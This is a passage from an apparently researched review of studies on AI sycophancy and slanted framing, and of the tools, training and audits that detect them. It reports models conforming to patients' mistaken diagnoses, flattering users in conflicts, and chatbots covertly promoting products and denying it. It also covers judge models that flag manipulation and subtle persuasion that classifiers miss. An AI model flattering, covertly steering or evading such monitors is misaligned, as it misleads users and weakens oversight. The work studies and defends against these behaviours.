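Zuo and colleagues also report that in every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis, which they take as a sign of systematic conformity. Exceeding a third is weak evidence of this, because each question had three wrong options and a model that picked one of them at random would match the patient a third of the time. The researchers had also made the patient prefer the wrong option that seemed most plausible, which would attract errors even with a neutral patient. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence that the patient's account misled the models.

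The simulation had no doctors for comparison, and they might have done badly with these patients too. The simulated patients were also deliberately stubborn, and the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. The stronger models lost less accuracy, but GPT-4o still got roughly one more case in twelve wrong.

To make the models more resistant, the researchers told them to look for bias in the patient's statements, to consider all relevant medical aspects, or to separate objective data from opinion before deciding. None of the three instructions helped reliably, so a user who ends her question with "be objective" may gain little. Passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model helped much more, although that model may have been better at diagnosis.

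A real patient may mistake the assistant's answer for a second opinion. She has emphasised the symptoms that fit her theory, and the assistant has reasoned from that emphasis, so its agreement seems to confirm what she suspected. If she checks the answer for a slant, she will look for one that someone else introduced, and the answer will match her own account of the facts.

### Sycophantic advice that users called objective

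The same thing can happen when people ask for advice about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

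Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the researchers report that the models' average was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, because they label each model by its distance from the human rate. The rates for general advice exclude replies that took no explicit position, which left only 885 of 3,027 replies for the typical model, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the others.

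Three preregistered experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

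| Experiment | Participants | Effect of affirmation on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were measured on seven-point scales, relative to the critical reply. They were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because participants knew more about them and already had firm views. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dilemma, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

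None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so they can't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which would make a neutral condition hard to build. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so a participant who had behaved well and talked to the critical version may have been the one who was misled.

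When its reply affirmed the user, the assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This omission is a form of emphasis framing, and it began with the user telling only one side of the story. A friend who knew both people might have supplied the other side, but the assistant had only the user's account.

The affirming version of the AI had instructions to justify whatever the user had done, and the critical version had instructions to condemn it. Participants did not seem to recognise this. In their written impressions after the conversations, many described the affirming version as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that such comments were about equally common for both versions.

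This is some of the most direct evidence that users fail to detect sycophancy, but the researchers counted remarks that participants volunteered, so they would have missed anyone who suspected flattery and didn't mention it. Both versions were also slanted, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have found a fair adviser more objective than either.

Participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the AI more after reading them and were more willing to use it again. In the experiment with labels, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Participants probably gave that rating after reading the reply, so being convinced could have made the adviser seem more objective, or seeing it as objective could have made them easier to convince. Either way, people who feel they have received an impartial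 judgement have little reason to question it.

Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement as much as the same reply with a human label. This agrees with Gallegos and colleagues' results for policy messages. A friendlier tone did not change participants' judgements of the conflict either, so watching for gushing language would not have protected them.

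### Checking figures against the source

A user can compare an assistant's output with the original document instead of questioning the assistant. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people did this with corporate reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They looked at tables from the reports and either accepted each value that an AI had extracted or flagged it as wrong. This task is closer to the flight simulations than to a conversation, since the right answer was in the table.

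Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged one. This small extra task made them flag fewer values and accept more wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Nor did it make a meaningful difference whether the AI's first three tables were all correct or all contained errors. This last result doesn't fit well with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which a good record makes people careless, although three tables are a short record.

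Questioning an assistant takes more effort than typing a number. The user has to put her doubt into words, read a reply that may be longer than the original answer and decide whether it resolves the doubt. If having to make a single extra entry discourages people from flagging a plain error, many probably won't ask about a vague suspicion of slant. They may also decide not to ask because they see no obvious mistake.

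Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including demographic factors such as age. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong values. Some participants had completed the attitude survey a week before the task, so their answers could not have been a reaction to it. The sceptics' higher accuracy suggests that they were not just rejecting everything, because flagging correct values would have lowered it.

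Suspicion of the aid did little to protect students in Skitka's flight simulations, but they also had to steer an aircraft. The people reading the emissions reports only had to compare values. Scepticism may help most when someone has the time and the means to act on it. Many physicians who followed wrong advice also had the means, but judging a diagnosis is much harder than comparing two numbers.

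### Facts, sources and emphasis

Challenging the assistant works best when the user asks for something she can check. The patient with the favourable summary could ask how many people stopped taking the drug and how many stopped taking the placebo, or what numbers "a third fewer heart attacks" is based on. She can look up the answers in the trial report. If the assistant gets one wrong, or cites a page that doesn't contain it, she can see the error even if the assistant confidently defends its answer.

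If she asks "Is this summary balanced?", the reply gives her nothing comparable to look up. The assistant might defend its selection with more statistics, as GPT-4 did with the consultants, or it might take her question as a hint and agree that it should have said more about the side effects. It could give either reply even if the summary were fair, because every summary omits something that the assistant could defend leaving out or apologise for.

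Asking about the assistant's motives has the same weakness. Some of the shopping chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested had instructions never to reveal that they were promoting a product, so their denials would have been worthless. When the slant is latent, there may be no instruction to reveal. A model's description of its own neutrality in one conversation is also no substitute for comparing many outputs, as Shu and colleagues did.

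Asking for the strongest case against the summary's conclusion is more useful. Some of the prompts that Adas and colleagues tested similarly asked for reasons and evidence that challenge the user's view. The reply could include the placebo comparison that the first answer left out, which the patient could then check. But an assistant can write a case against almost any conclusion, including a well-supported one, so receiving one does not show that the first answer was slanted. The patient still has to decide whether the new facts matter enough that a fair summary would have included them.

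She also needs some idea of what to ask. A patient who knows that people often stop a treatment because of side effects will ask about dropouts, and a doctor will ask how the dropout rate compares with the placebo group's. Someone with no background knowledge may ask only about the benefit that the summary already emphasised, and get accurate answers that make the drug look even better.

Researchers could test how much questioning helps by giving people either a slanted or a fair summary of a study and telling some of them to question the assistant before judging the summary. Some of these questioners could ask whatever they liked, while others could use a list of specific requests, such as for the number of dropouts in each group of the study. General questions about balance would probably make people more suspicious of both summaries. Specific requests are more likely to expose only the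 slanted one, but whoever writes the list has to know which facts a summary might leave out.

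## Tools and training meant to make framing visible

Questioning an assistant works best for people who already know which facts a summary might leave out. For everyone else, researchers have proposed tools that supply a comparison or flag suspect passages, designs that make users think before accepting an answer, and lessons on how language models work. Any of these could help people tell slanted analysis from fair analysis, or could just make them more suspicious of both.

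### The same facts framed another way

A tool could show each answer next to a counter-framed version, which uses the same source to favour the opposite conclusion. The table shows both versions for the invented drug trial. Bold type marks facts that the first summary leaves out and that a reader couldn't calculate from it.

| Summary that favours the drug | Counter-framed version |
|---|---|
| In a year-long trial, the drug cut heart attacks by a third. Patients tolerated it well, and 95% of them were still taking it at the end of the year. | In a year-long trial, **97% of patients on the placebo had no heart attack**, and **the drug raised this to 98%**. Of every 1,000 patients, 50 gave up the drug, but **only 20 gave up the placebo**. |

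The patient couldn't have worked out from the first summary how common heart attacks were without the drug. "Cut by a third" would also be true if heart attacks had fallen from 300 in 1,000 to 200, which would be a much better reason to take the drug. She also needs to know how many people stopped taking the placebo, because some people will stop taking any pill.

The counter-framed version is also slanted. It never mentions that heart attacks fell by a third, and the word "only" makes the drug's dropout rate sound worse. Neither version explains why patients stopped or how serious the heart attacks were. Two summaries by the same assistant can easily omit the same facts, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

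The evidence that contrast helps comes mainly from experiments on related questions. When Tversky and Kahneman put the combined outcomes of two pairs of gambles side by side, everyone chose the better pair. Amsalem and Zoizner found that political frames had smaller effects when people saw competing ones. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment, a one-sided summary influenced readers even though four search results on the same page supported the opposite view. Lining up the two versions fact by fact may work better than leaving readers to find the other side themselves.

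Those results concern influence. To help users tell slanted summaries from fair ones, a comparison has to look different when the summary is fair. The table would look different, because the second summary would contain no bold type if the first had given the placebo figures. However, a 60-page trial report contains hundreds of facts that no short summary could include, and a tool that marked all of them would make every summary look slanted, so the designer would still have to decide which omissions matter.

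Counter-framing can also mislead. If the evidence strongly supports one conclusion, an equally long and fluent case for the other side may make the question look more open than it is.

### A second model's answer

Asking a different assistant the same question doesn't require the user to define an opposite side. This should work best when only one provider's assistant has the slant. The shopping chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested had hidden instructions to promote certain books, and a model without those instructions would not have been steered toward the same ones.

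Checking one assistant's analysis against another's should work less well when the models share a slant, which they might because they learn from similar text and human feedback. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, on average, endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did. Someone who tells a second assistant the same one-sided story about a quarrel will probably get the same sympathy, and may take it as independent confirmation.

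Disagreement between the two answers is also hard to interpret, since it doesn't show which one is slanted. A single model can give noticeably different answers to the same question, so some disagreement is due to chance. The second answer is most useful for specific facts that the first one lacked, which the user can then look up.

### Classifiers that flag persuasive language

A classifier could check an answer before the user reads it and highlight suspicious passages. The simplest kind is a language model asked whether a text contains persuasion. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* They started with news articles, diplomats' posts on X and Reddit debates that people had already labelled as persuasive or not. Language models then rewrote the persuasive texts, making the persuasion either stronger or "more subtle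 and harder to detect", or wrote new persuasive texts from a one-sentence summary.

The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of persuasive texts that the classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Half the texts were persuasive, so a classifier that flagged every text would score 0.67. These are the results for English news:

| Classifier | Human-written | AI, subtle | AI, intensified | AI, from a summary |
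|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The classifiers were better at detecting overt AI persuasion than human persuasion, and much worse at detecting subtle AI persuasion. The same pattern appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. Gemma and Gemini seem to do better on subtle texts, but their F1 scores of 0.65 are slightly below what flagging every text would score. On the Reddit debates, no classifier did noticeably better than flagging everything would, even on human-written texts. F1 scores don't show whether a classifier flags too much or too little, so they can't show which model is best at telling persuasive texts from others.

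The subtle versions used plain statements and words such as "might" more often than the human originals. Annotators agreed that nearly all of a sample of the generated texts were persuasive, but the researchers did not test whether the texts changed anyone's mind. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots persuaded fewer shoppers when instructed to be subtle, so persuasion that is harder to detect may also be weaker.

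All four classifiers are older or smaller models, and stronger ones may do better. But a stronger classifier of this kind would still detect persuasive language, and the favourable summary of the drug trial contains very little. No classifier could determine from the summary alone how many people stopped taking the placebo. It would also need the trial report and a way to assess which of the missing facts mattered.

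### Looking for a slant without knowing its kind

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models can detect a wider range of hidden steering. Their ten categories include covert product promotion, political slant through selective framing, false claims of consensus, and unsafe code. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with instructions that produced one of these behaviours in half the answers. The behaviour was always obvious and confined to a single reply, so these cases were easier to detect than many that users would meet.

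Other models then judged the answers. In one version of the test, the judge got a description of the behaviour to look for. In another, it got only a general question about manipulation, which is closer to the position of someone who doesn't know what kind of slant to expect. The table shows results for the general question. The d′ values are approximate because they come from rates averaged over the ten categories.

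| Judge | Manipulative answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.6 |

Srivastav and colleagues emphasise that o3 and Claude Opus 4 failed in opposite ways, one missing half of the manipulation and the other flagging most of the clean answers. Judging by their d′ values, the two models were about equally good at telling manipulative answers from clean ones but differed greatly in how readily they flagged an answer. A designer could perhaps adjust that readiness, but improving a model's ability to tell the answers apart looks harder, since GPT-5.4 was only slightly better at it than the older GPT-4.1.

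A precise description of the behaviour helped GPT-5.4, which then flagged 82% of manipulative answers and 11% of clean ones. Given all ten descriptions at once, it again flagged 82% of manipulative answers, but its false alarms rose to 21%. Srivastav and colleagues count the ten descriptions as an improvement over the general question because the F1 score rose. But compared with the general question, the ten descriptions raised GPT-5.4's hits by 9 points and its false alarms by 11, much as a general warning might do to a person.

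The researchers also read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to treat a manipulative answer as harmless. Simpler classifiers, which compare texts numerically, did even worse. They had largely learned to recognise the topics in their training examples, and for several categories their F1 scores fell below 0.15 when the same behaviour appeared in a new context.

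Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the proportion p of answers that are manipulative:

precision = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

If 50 of 1,000 answers were manipulative, GPT-5.4 would flag about 37 of them at the rates in the table, along with 95 of the 950 clean answers. Only 28% of its flags would be correct, and users might reasonably learn to ignore them. If 10 of 1,000 answers were manipulative, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

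Srivastav and colleagues expect most of these behaviours to be rare in ordinary use. That seems plausible for deliberate manipulation, but milder slants may be common. In Alessa and colleagues' study, the tone labels for summaries and their sources differed in about a quarter of cases. If a quarter of answers were slanted and GPT-5.4 kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, 71% of the answers it flagged would be slanted. But it would probably catch a smaller share of subtle slants, as the persuasion classifiers did.

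The measured false-alarm rates may also be somewhat too high, because an answer that counted as clean could contain a manipulative feature that nobody had asked for, and a judge that correctly flagged it would be counted as raising a false alarm. Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear what an answer free of manipulation would look like, so even a perfect judge would have no agreed standard to apply.

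### A million claims in five framings

Designers of tools that recognise loaded wording need many examples of the same claim worded differently. De Lima and colleagues built such a collection, FrameRef, and used claims from it in the experiment on false claims. FrameRef contains about 1.07 million claims, made from two earlier sets of statements that people had checked against Wikipedia. A language model restated each original statement in five framings: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige.

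One original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The consensus version adds "It is widely acknowledged that", and the sensationalist version adds "Blasting onto the music scene". A second model checked whether each restatement kept the original claim and rejected about 8% of them.

The check wasn't perfect. The emotional version calls Texas the birthplace of "the legendary blues guitarist" but omits Dallas. Someone who believed that Vaughan was born in Austin would reject the original and accept this version for a reason unrelated to emotion. A tool trained on such pairs could misclassify a loss of information as a change of style.

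FrameRef could help a tool show a plain sentence next to a loaded one, or rewrite the loaded one. De Lima and colleagues instead used it to train models that simulate people who fall for a particular framing. They also asked 120 people whether each claim was true, but not whether its wording was slanted, so the results don't show how well people detect the five framings. The results do suggest that knowing a subject offers limited protection. As people's stated familiarity with a topic rose, they became more confident but rejected fewer false claims.

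The dataset excludes most moral and political frames, as well as frames that stress a claim's consequences, because these usually add implications to the claim. It therefore covers something close to equivalence framing and largely leaves out emphasis framing. A tool trained on it might flag "legendary" in a summary, but it would not have been trained to detect missing placebo figures.

### Forming a view before seeing the answer

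Other designs leave the answer unchanged and try to change how people read it. A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes people think before they rely on an AI, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing an explanation next to the AI's recommendation did.

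People also tended to trust and prefer a system less when they performed better with it, so if a company lets customers choose their own settings, few may choose the protective one. The benefits were largest among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has since applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, and examines trust, over-reliance and perceived critical thinking.

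A recorded first view, like the first rankings that Hayden and colleagues' medical students wrote down, would help most with self-recognition. But it doesn't stop people from being influenced. Participants in Epstein and Robertson's experiments chose a candidate before they searched, and those in Fisher and colleagues' budget task divided the money before they discussed it with the chatbot, yet both groups shifted. Neither study included people who skipped the first step, so recording a view might still have made the shifts smaller.

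Someone asking about an unfamiliar drug has no view to record. She could instead write down what she wants to know, such as how likely a heart attack is without the drug, and then check whether the summary includes it. This would direct her attention to omissions, but only of information she had thought to ask for.

### A chatbot that answers with questions

An assistant could also prompt users to reflect. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no chatbot, a second could consult one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. The fourth group also had to consult the chatbot, but their version was instructed to give no answers and to ask open-ended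 questions, such as what the user was assuming or how the problem would look from another person's point of view.

The slant in this trial was in the scenarios, and BIT had not instructed any chatbot to favour a conclusion. The trial therefore tests whether an assistant can protect people from someone else's misleading presentation. Each scenario had two versions, and the table shows how far people's choices differed between them. A smaller difference means less bias.

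| Change in the scenario | No chatbot | Chatbot that gave answers | Chatbot that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger non-refundable payment for the worse of two meeting rooms | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| One unlucky trip on the more reliable of two taxi routes | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| An extra magazine offer that nobody should want | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

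The second column shows results for people who had to consult the chatbot. In a fourth scenario, BIT mentioned a random number and then asked how many babies are born in the US each day. Changing that number from 100 to 50,000 moved the typical estimate by about 24,000 among people without a chatbot and by about 2,000 among those who had to consult the chatbot that gave answers.

The chatbot that asked questions didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. Its one clear effect was making people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. The chatbot that gave answers reduced three biases because it usually gave good advice. A user who follows good advice may follow slanted advice just as readily, so the reduction isn't evidence that people got better at detecting a slant.

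In the magazine scenario, the same chatbot made the bias worse. People chose between an online subscription and a more expensive bundle of print and online access. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle, which makes the bundle look like a bargain. BIT found that the chatbot could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the bundle, and still recommend the bundle as "the most logical choice".

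BIT later gave everyone two new scenarios without a chatbot and found no significant differences between the groups, so any help the chatbots had given did not carry over.

The results are also uncertain because many people dropped out. Only 65% of those assigned to the chatbot that asked questions finished the study, compared with 94% of those without one. BIT calculated that the differences between groups could shrink substantially or even reverse if the people who left differed as much as possible from those who stayed. Some people may have left because replies took up to ten seconds. Whatever the reason, a high dropout rate is a practical problem for a tool that people are free to ignore.

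### Error warnings and more detailed ratings

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) recorded how people checked an AI's work as well as what they decided. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification. It also underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

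One group read that similar systems can make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. A control group got only basic instructions. The researchers also varied whether the opening page gave each applicant a single matching score or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

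The warning about errors told people to check but not where to look, and it increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages with details of applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second, most of the warned group's extra effort was time spent on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which didn't reveal the errors. Only four of the 18 measures of checking differed reliably between these groups, and three of those concerned the transcripts.

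The warned group did not choose better applicants. It averaged 4.4 correct choices out of five in both tasks, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 in the control group. These scores left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit. But the warned group rated its own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. Someone who has checked several parts of an AI's answer may feel reassured without finding what was wrong with it.

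Telling people that they were responsible had no measurable effect on how much they checked or how well they chose. People who saw separate ratings spent longer on the opening page (181 seconds compared with 106 in the first task), probably because it had more to read, but they didn't open more of the pages behind it or choose better applicants. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, but their results don't support that advice.

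People who checked more chose better applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for time, clicks and pages at the level where the errors were visible. This fits the idea that checking helps, but more careful people may both check more and judge better. Skitka's flight simulator training explained specific kinds of error and reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed, whereas the dashboard warning only mentioned that errors were possible.

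### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes that puts the user in the role of a language model in training. The user first picks the most likely next word in a sentence, then imitates sample answers, and finally chooses which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A score changes after each choice. Some exercises cover persuasion, including appeals to credibility, appeals to emotion, and messages tailored to the recipient.

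The researchers compared 141 people who completed the tutorial with 133 who watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three agents based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and prioritized those marked "Featured". Participants knew they wouldn't really pay anything.

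| Agent | Persuaded, video | Persuaded, LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjustment for background differences, the tutorial led to a 42% reduction in the odds of being persuaded. This is the same result as the fall of 11 percentage points, though it sounds larger. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. The reduction was not significant for any of the three agents individually, and in the researchers' further analysis the overall effect just missed significance (p = 0.053).

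It is also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after LLMimic and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video, so general distrust can't easily explain the difference between the groups. LLMimic users rated their own AI literacy higher, but people with higher ratings were not reliably harder to persuade.

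The experiment didn't test whether people could detect a slant. Every agent was trying to persuade, so there was no neutral agent for measuring false alarms, and nobody asked participants whether the advice had favoured something. The closest measure is a question about whether they realise when AI is influencing their everyday decisions. LLMimic users averaged 5.53 out of 7 and video viewers 5.42, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants answered this question before they met the agents, so it measures their general confidence rather than what they noticed in the conversation.

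Their choices give little sign that they distinguished between the two requests either. LLMimic lowered agreement with the charity by 6.7 points and agreement with the agent without a cause by 6.2. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may have built a general resistance to persuasion, which could also make people reject good advice. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more than video viewers to the charity and less to the agent without a cause. The researchers see this as a sign that people responded differently to legitimate and dubious requests, but only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the agent without a cause.

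Fan and colleagues also find it encouraging that LLMimic users rated the hotel agent as more truthful, at 6.17 out of 7 compared with 5.31. This rating was based on whether users said they had enough information to make an informed decision. A higher score may mean that they had gathered more information, since they spent longer with the agent, but it could equally mean that the tutorial left them more confident in an agent that was promoting particular hotels. Someone who had noticed the agent leaving something out would probably have given a lower score.

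## Audits, developers' rules and law

A user who reads one answer can miss a slant that appears only across many answers. Suppose an assistant summarises the invented drug trial for thousands of patients, and each summary opens with either the fall in heart attacks or the number of people who stopped taking the drug. Both openings are reasonable. If 55% of the summaries open with the benefit, the assistant leans slightly towards the drug, but no single patient has received an unfair summary. For the same reason, Shu and colleagues had to compare many outputs to find GPT-4o's latent bias.

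### How many answers it takes to find a small lean

An auditor who wants to tell 55% from 50% has to allow for chance. By the usual convention, she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a lean when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). On the normal curve, these two requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of answers she needs is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]²

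The numerator is about 1.40. Dividing it by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780 answers. Larger leans can be found with far fewer answers.

| Share of answers that favour one side | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 90% | about 10 |

A patient who asks about a drug two or three times could detect only the most extreme of these leans, however carefully she reads.

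The calculation also assumes that the auditor classifies every answer correctly. If she mislabels one in ten, a true 55% will look like 54%, and she will need about 1,220 answers. She also has to know that a fair assistant would split its openings evenly. That is debatable, because preventing heart attacks may be the most important thing about the drug.

### Making the same request from opposing sides

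In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor makes the same request from two opposing positions and compares the replies, which avoids having to define a neutral answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses this method with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, most of them American. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.

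Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether both replies in a pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused the request.

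Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (instructions a company places before every conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the scores aren't fully comparable. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

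A model can score highly on the test by writing two equally one-sided essays, but a user requests only one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models, but did so in only 46% of its replies. This isn't a fault in itself, because many of the prompts asked for one-sided writing. An assistant could also write equally good cases for and against the drug in the invented trial, yet favour the drug whenever a patient asks for a summary.

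OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also covers neutral requests. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. They often contain different questions, so they are not strict pairs. On the Mexican border, for example, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border.

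GPT-5 thinking graded each answer separately from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying it with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to engage without good reason.

The fourth kind of bias, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, is close to emphasis framing and was among the three most common kinds when bias appeared. The worst-case scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Charged prompts led to moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect.

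OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. But those answers include recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could still show signs of bias. The method is poorly suited to finding a small, consistent lean, because the score records how biased each answer is but not which side it favours.

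### Developers who grade their own models

In both evaluations, the developer wrote the test, chose the grading criteria and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and checked some of the results with GPT-5 as a second grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

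Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs passed. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Agreement between two language models also doesn't show that they are right, since both could overlook the same kind of slant.

The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, had the same instructions but applied different standards to uneven answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer was clearly more persuasive, with deeper arguments or better evidence. Claude failed these pairs. An audit of framing needs to catch such differences in emphasis.

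Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The number of failed pairs fell from roughly 69 to 23. The gain came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user, so it is weak evidence of whether the model's ordinary summaries became fairer. A Claude model again did the grading. With so few failures left, the test can hardly distinguish between new models, and any remaining slant may be of a kind that the grader doesn't penalise.

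### Audits by outsiders

Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit by independent researchers before Sweden's 2026 election. They used six models to generate about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal, and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models did not favour any one party and mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, deviating markedly on migration, crime and gender. However, the middle is still a political position, and a text classified as neutral overall may give one side's arguments more space.

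Audits can also ask users to judge a model's slant. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. This kind of audit doesn't rely on the developer's own grading, but it introduces users' biases. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants judged a writing assistant's balance partly by whether they agreed with it.

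Most audits send prompts through a developer interface, which leaves out the product's memory of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) therefore tested the accounts of 160 American ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each participant's account received the same political questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies, given no indication of which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

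ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. To account for this chance variation, the researchers took the average gap in ratings between answers with and without memory, and subtracted the average gap between two answers in the same setting. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the participant's own party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

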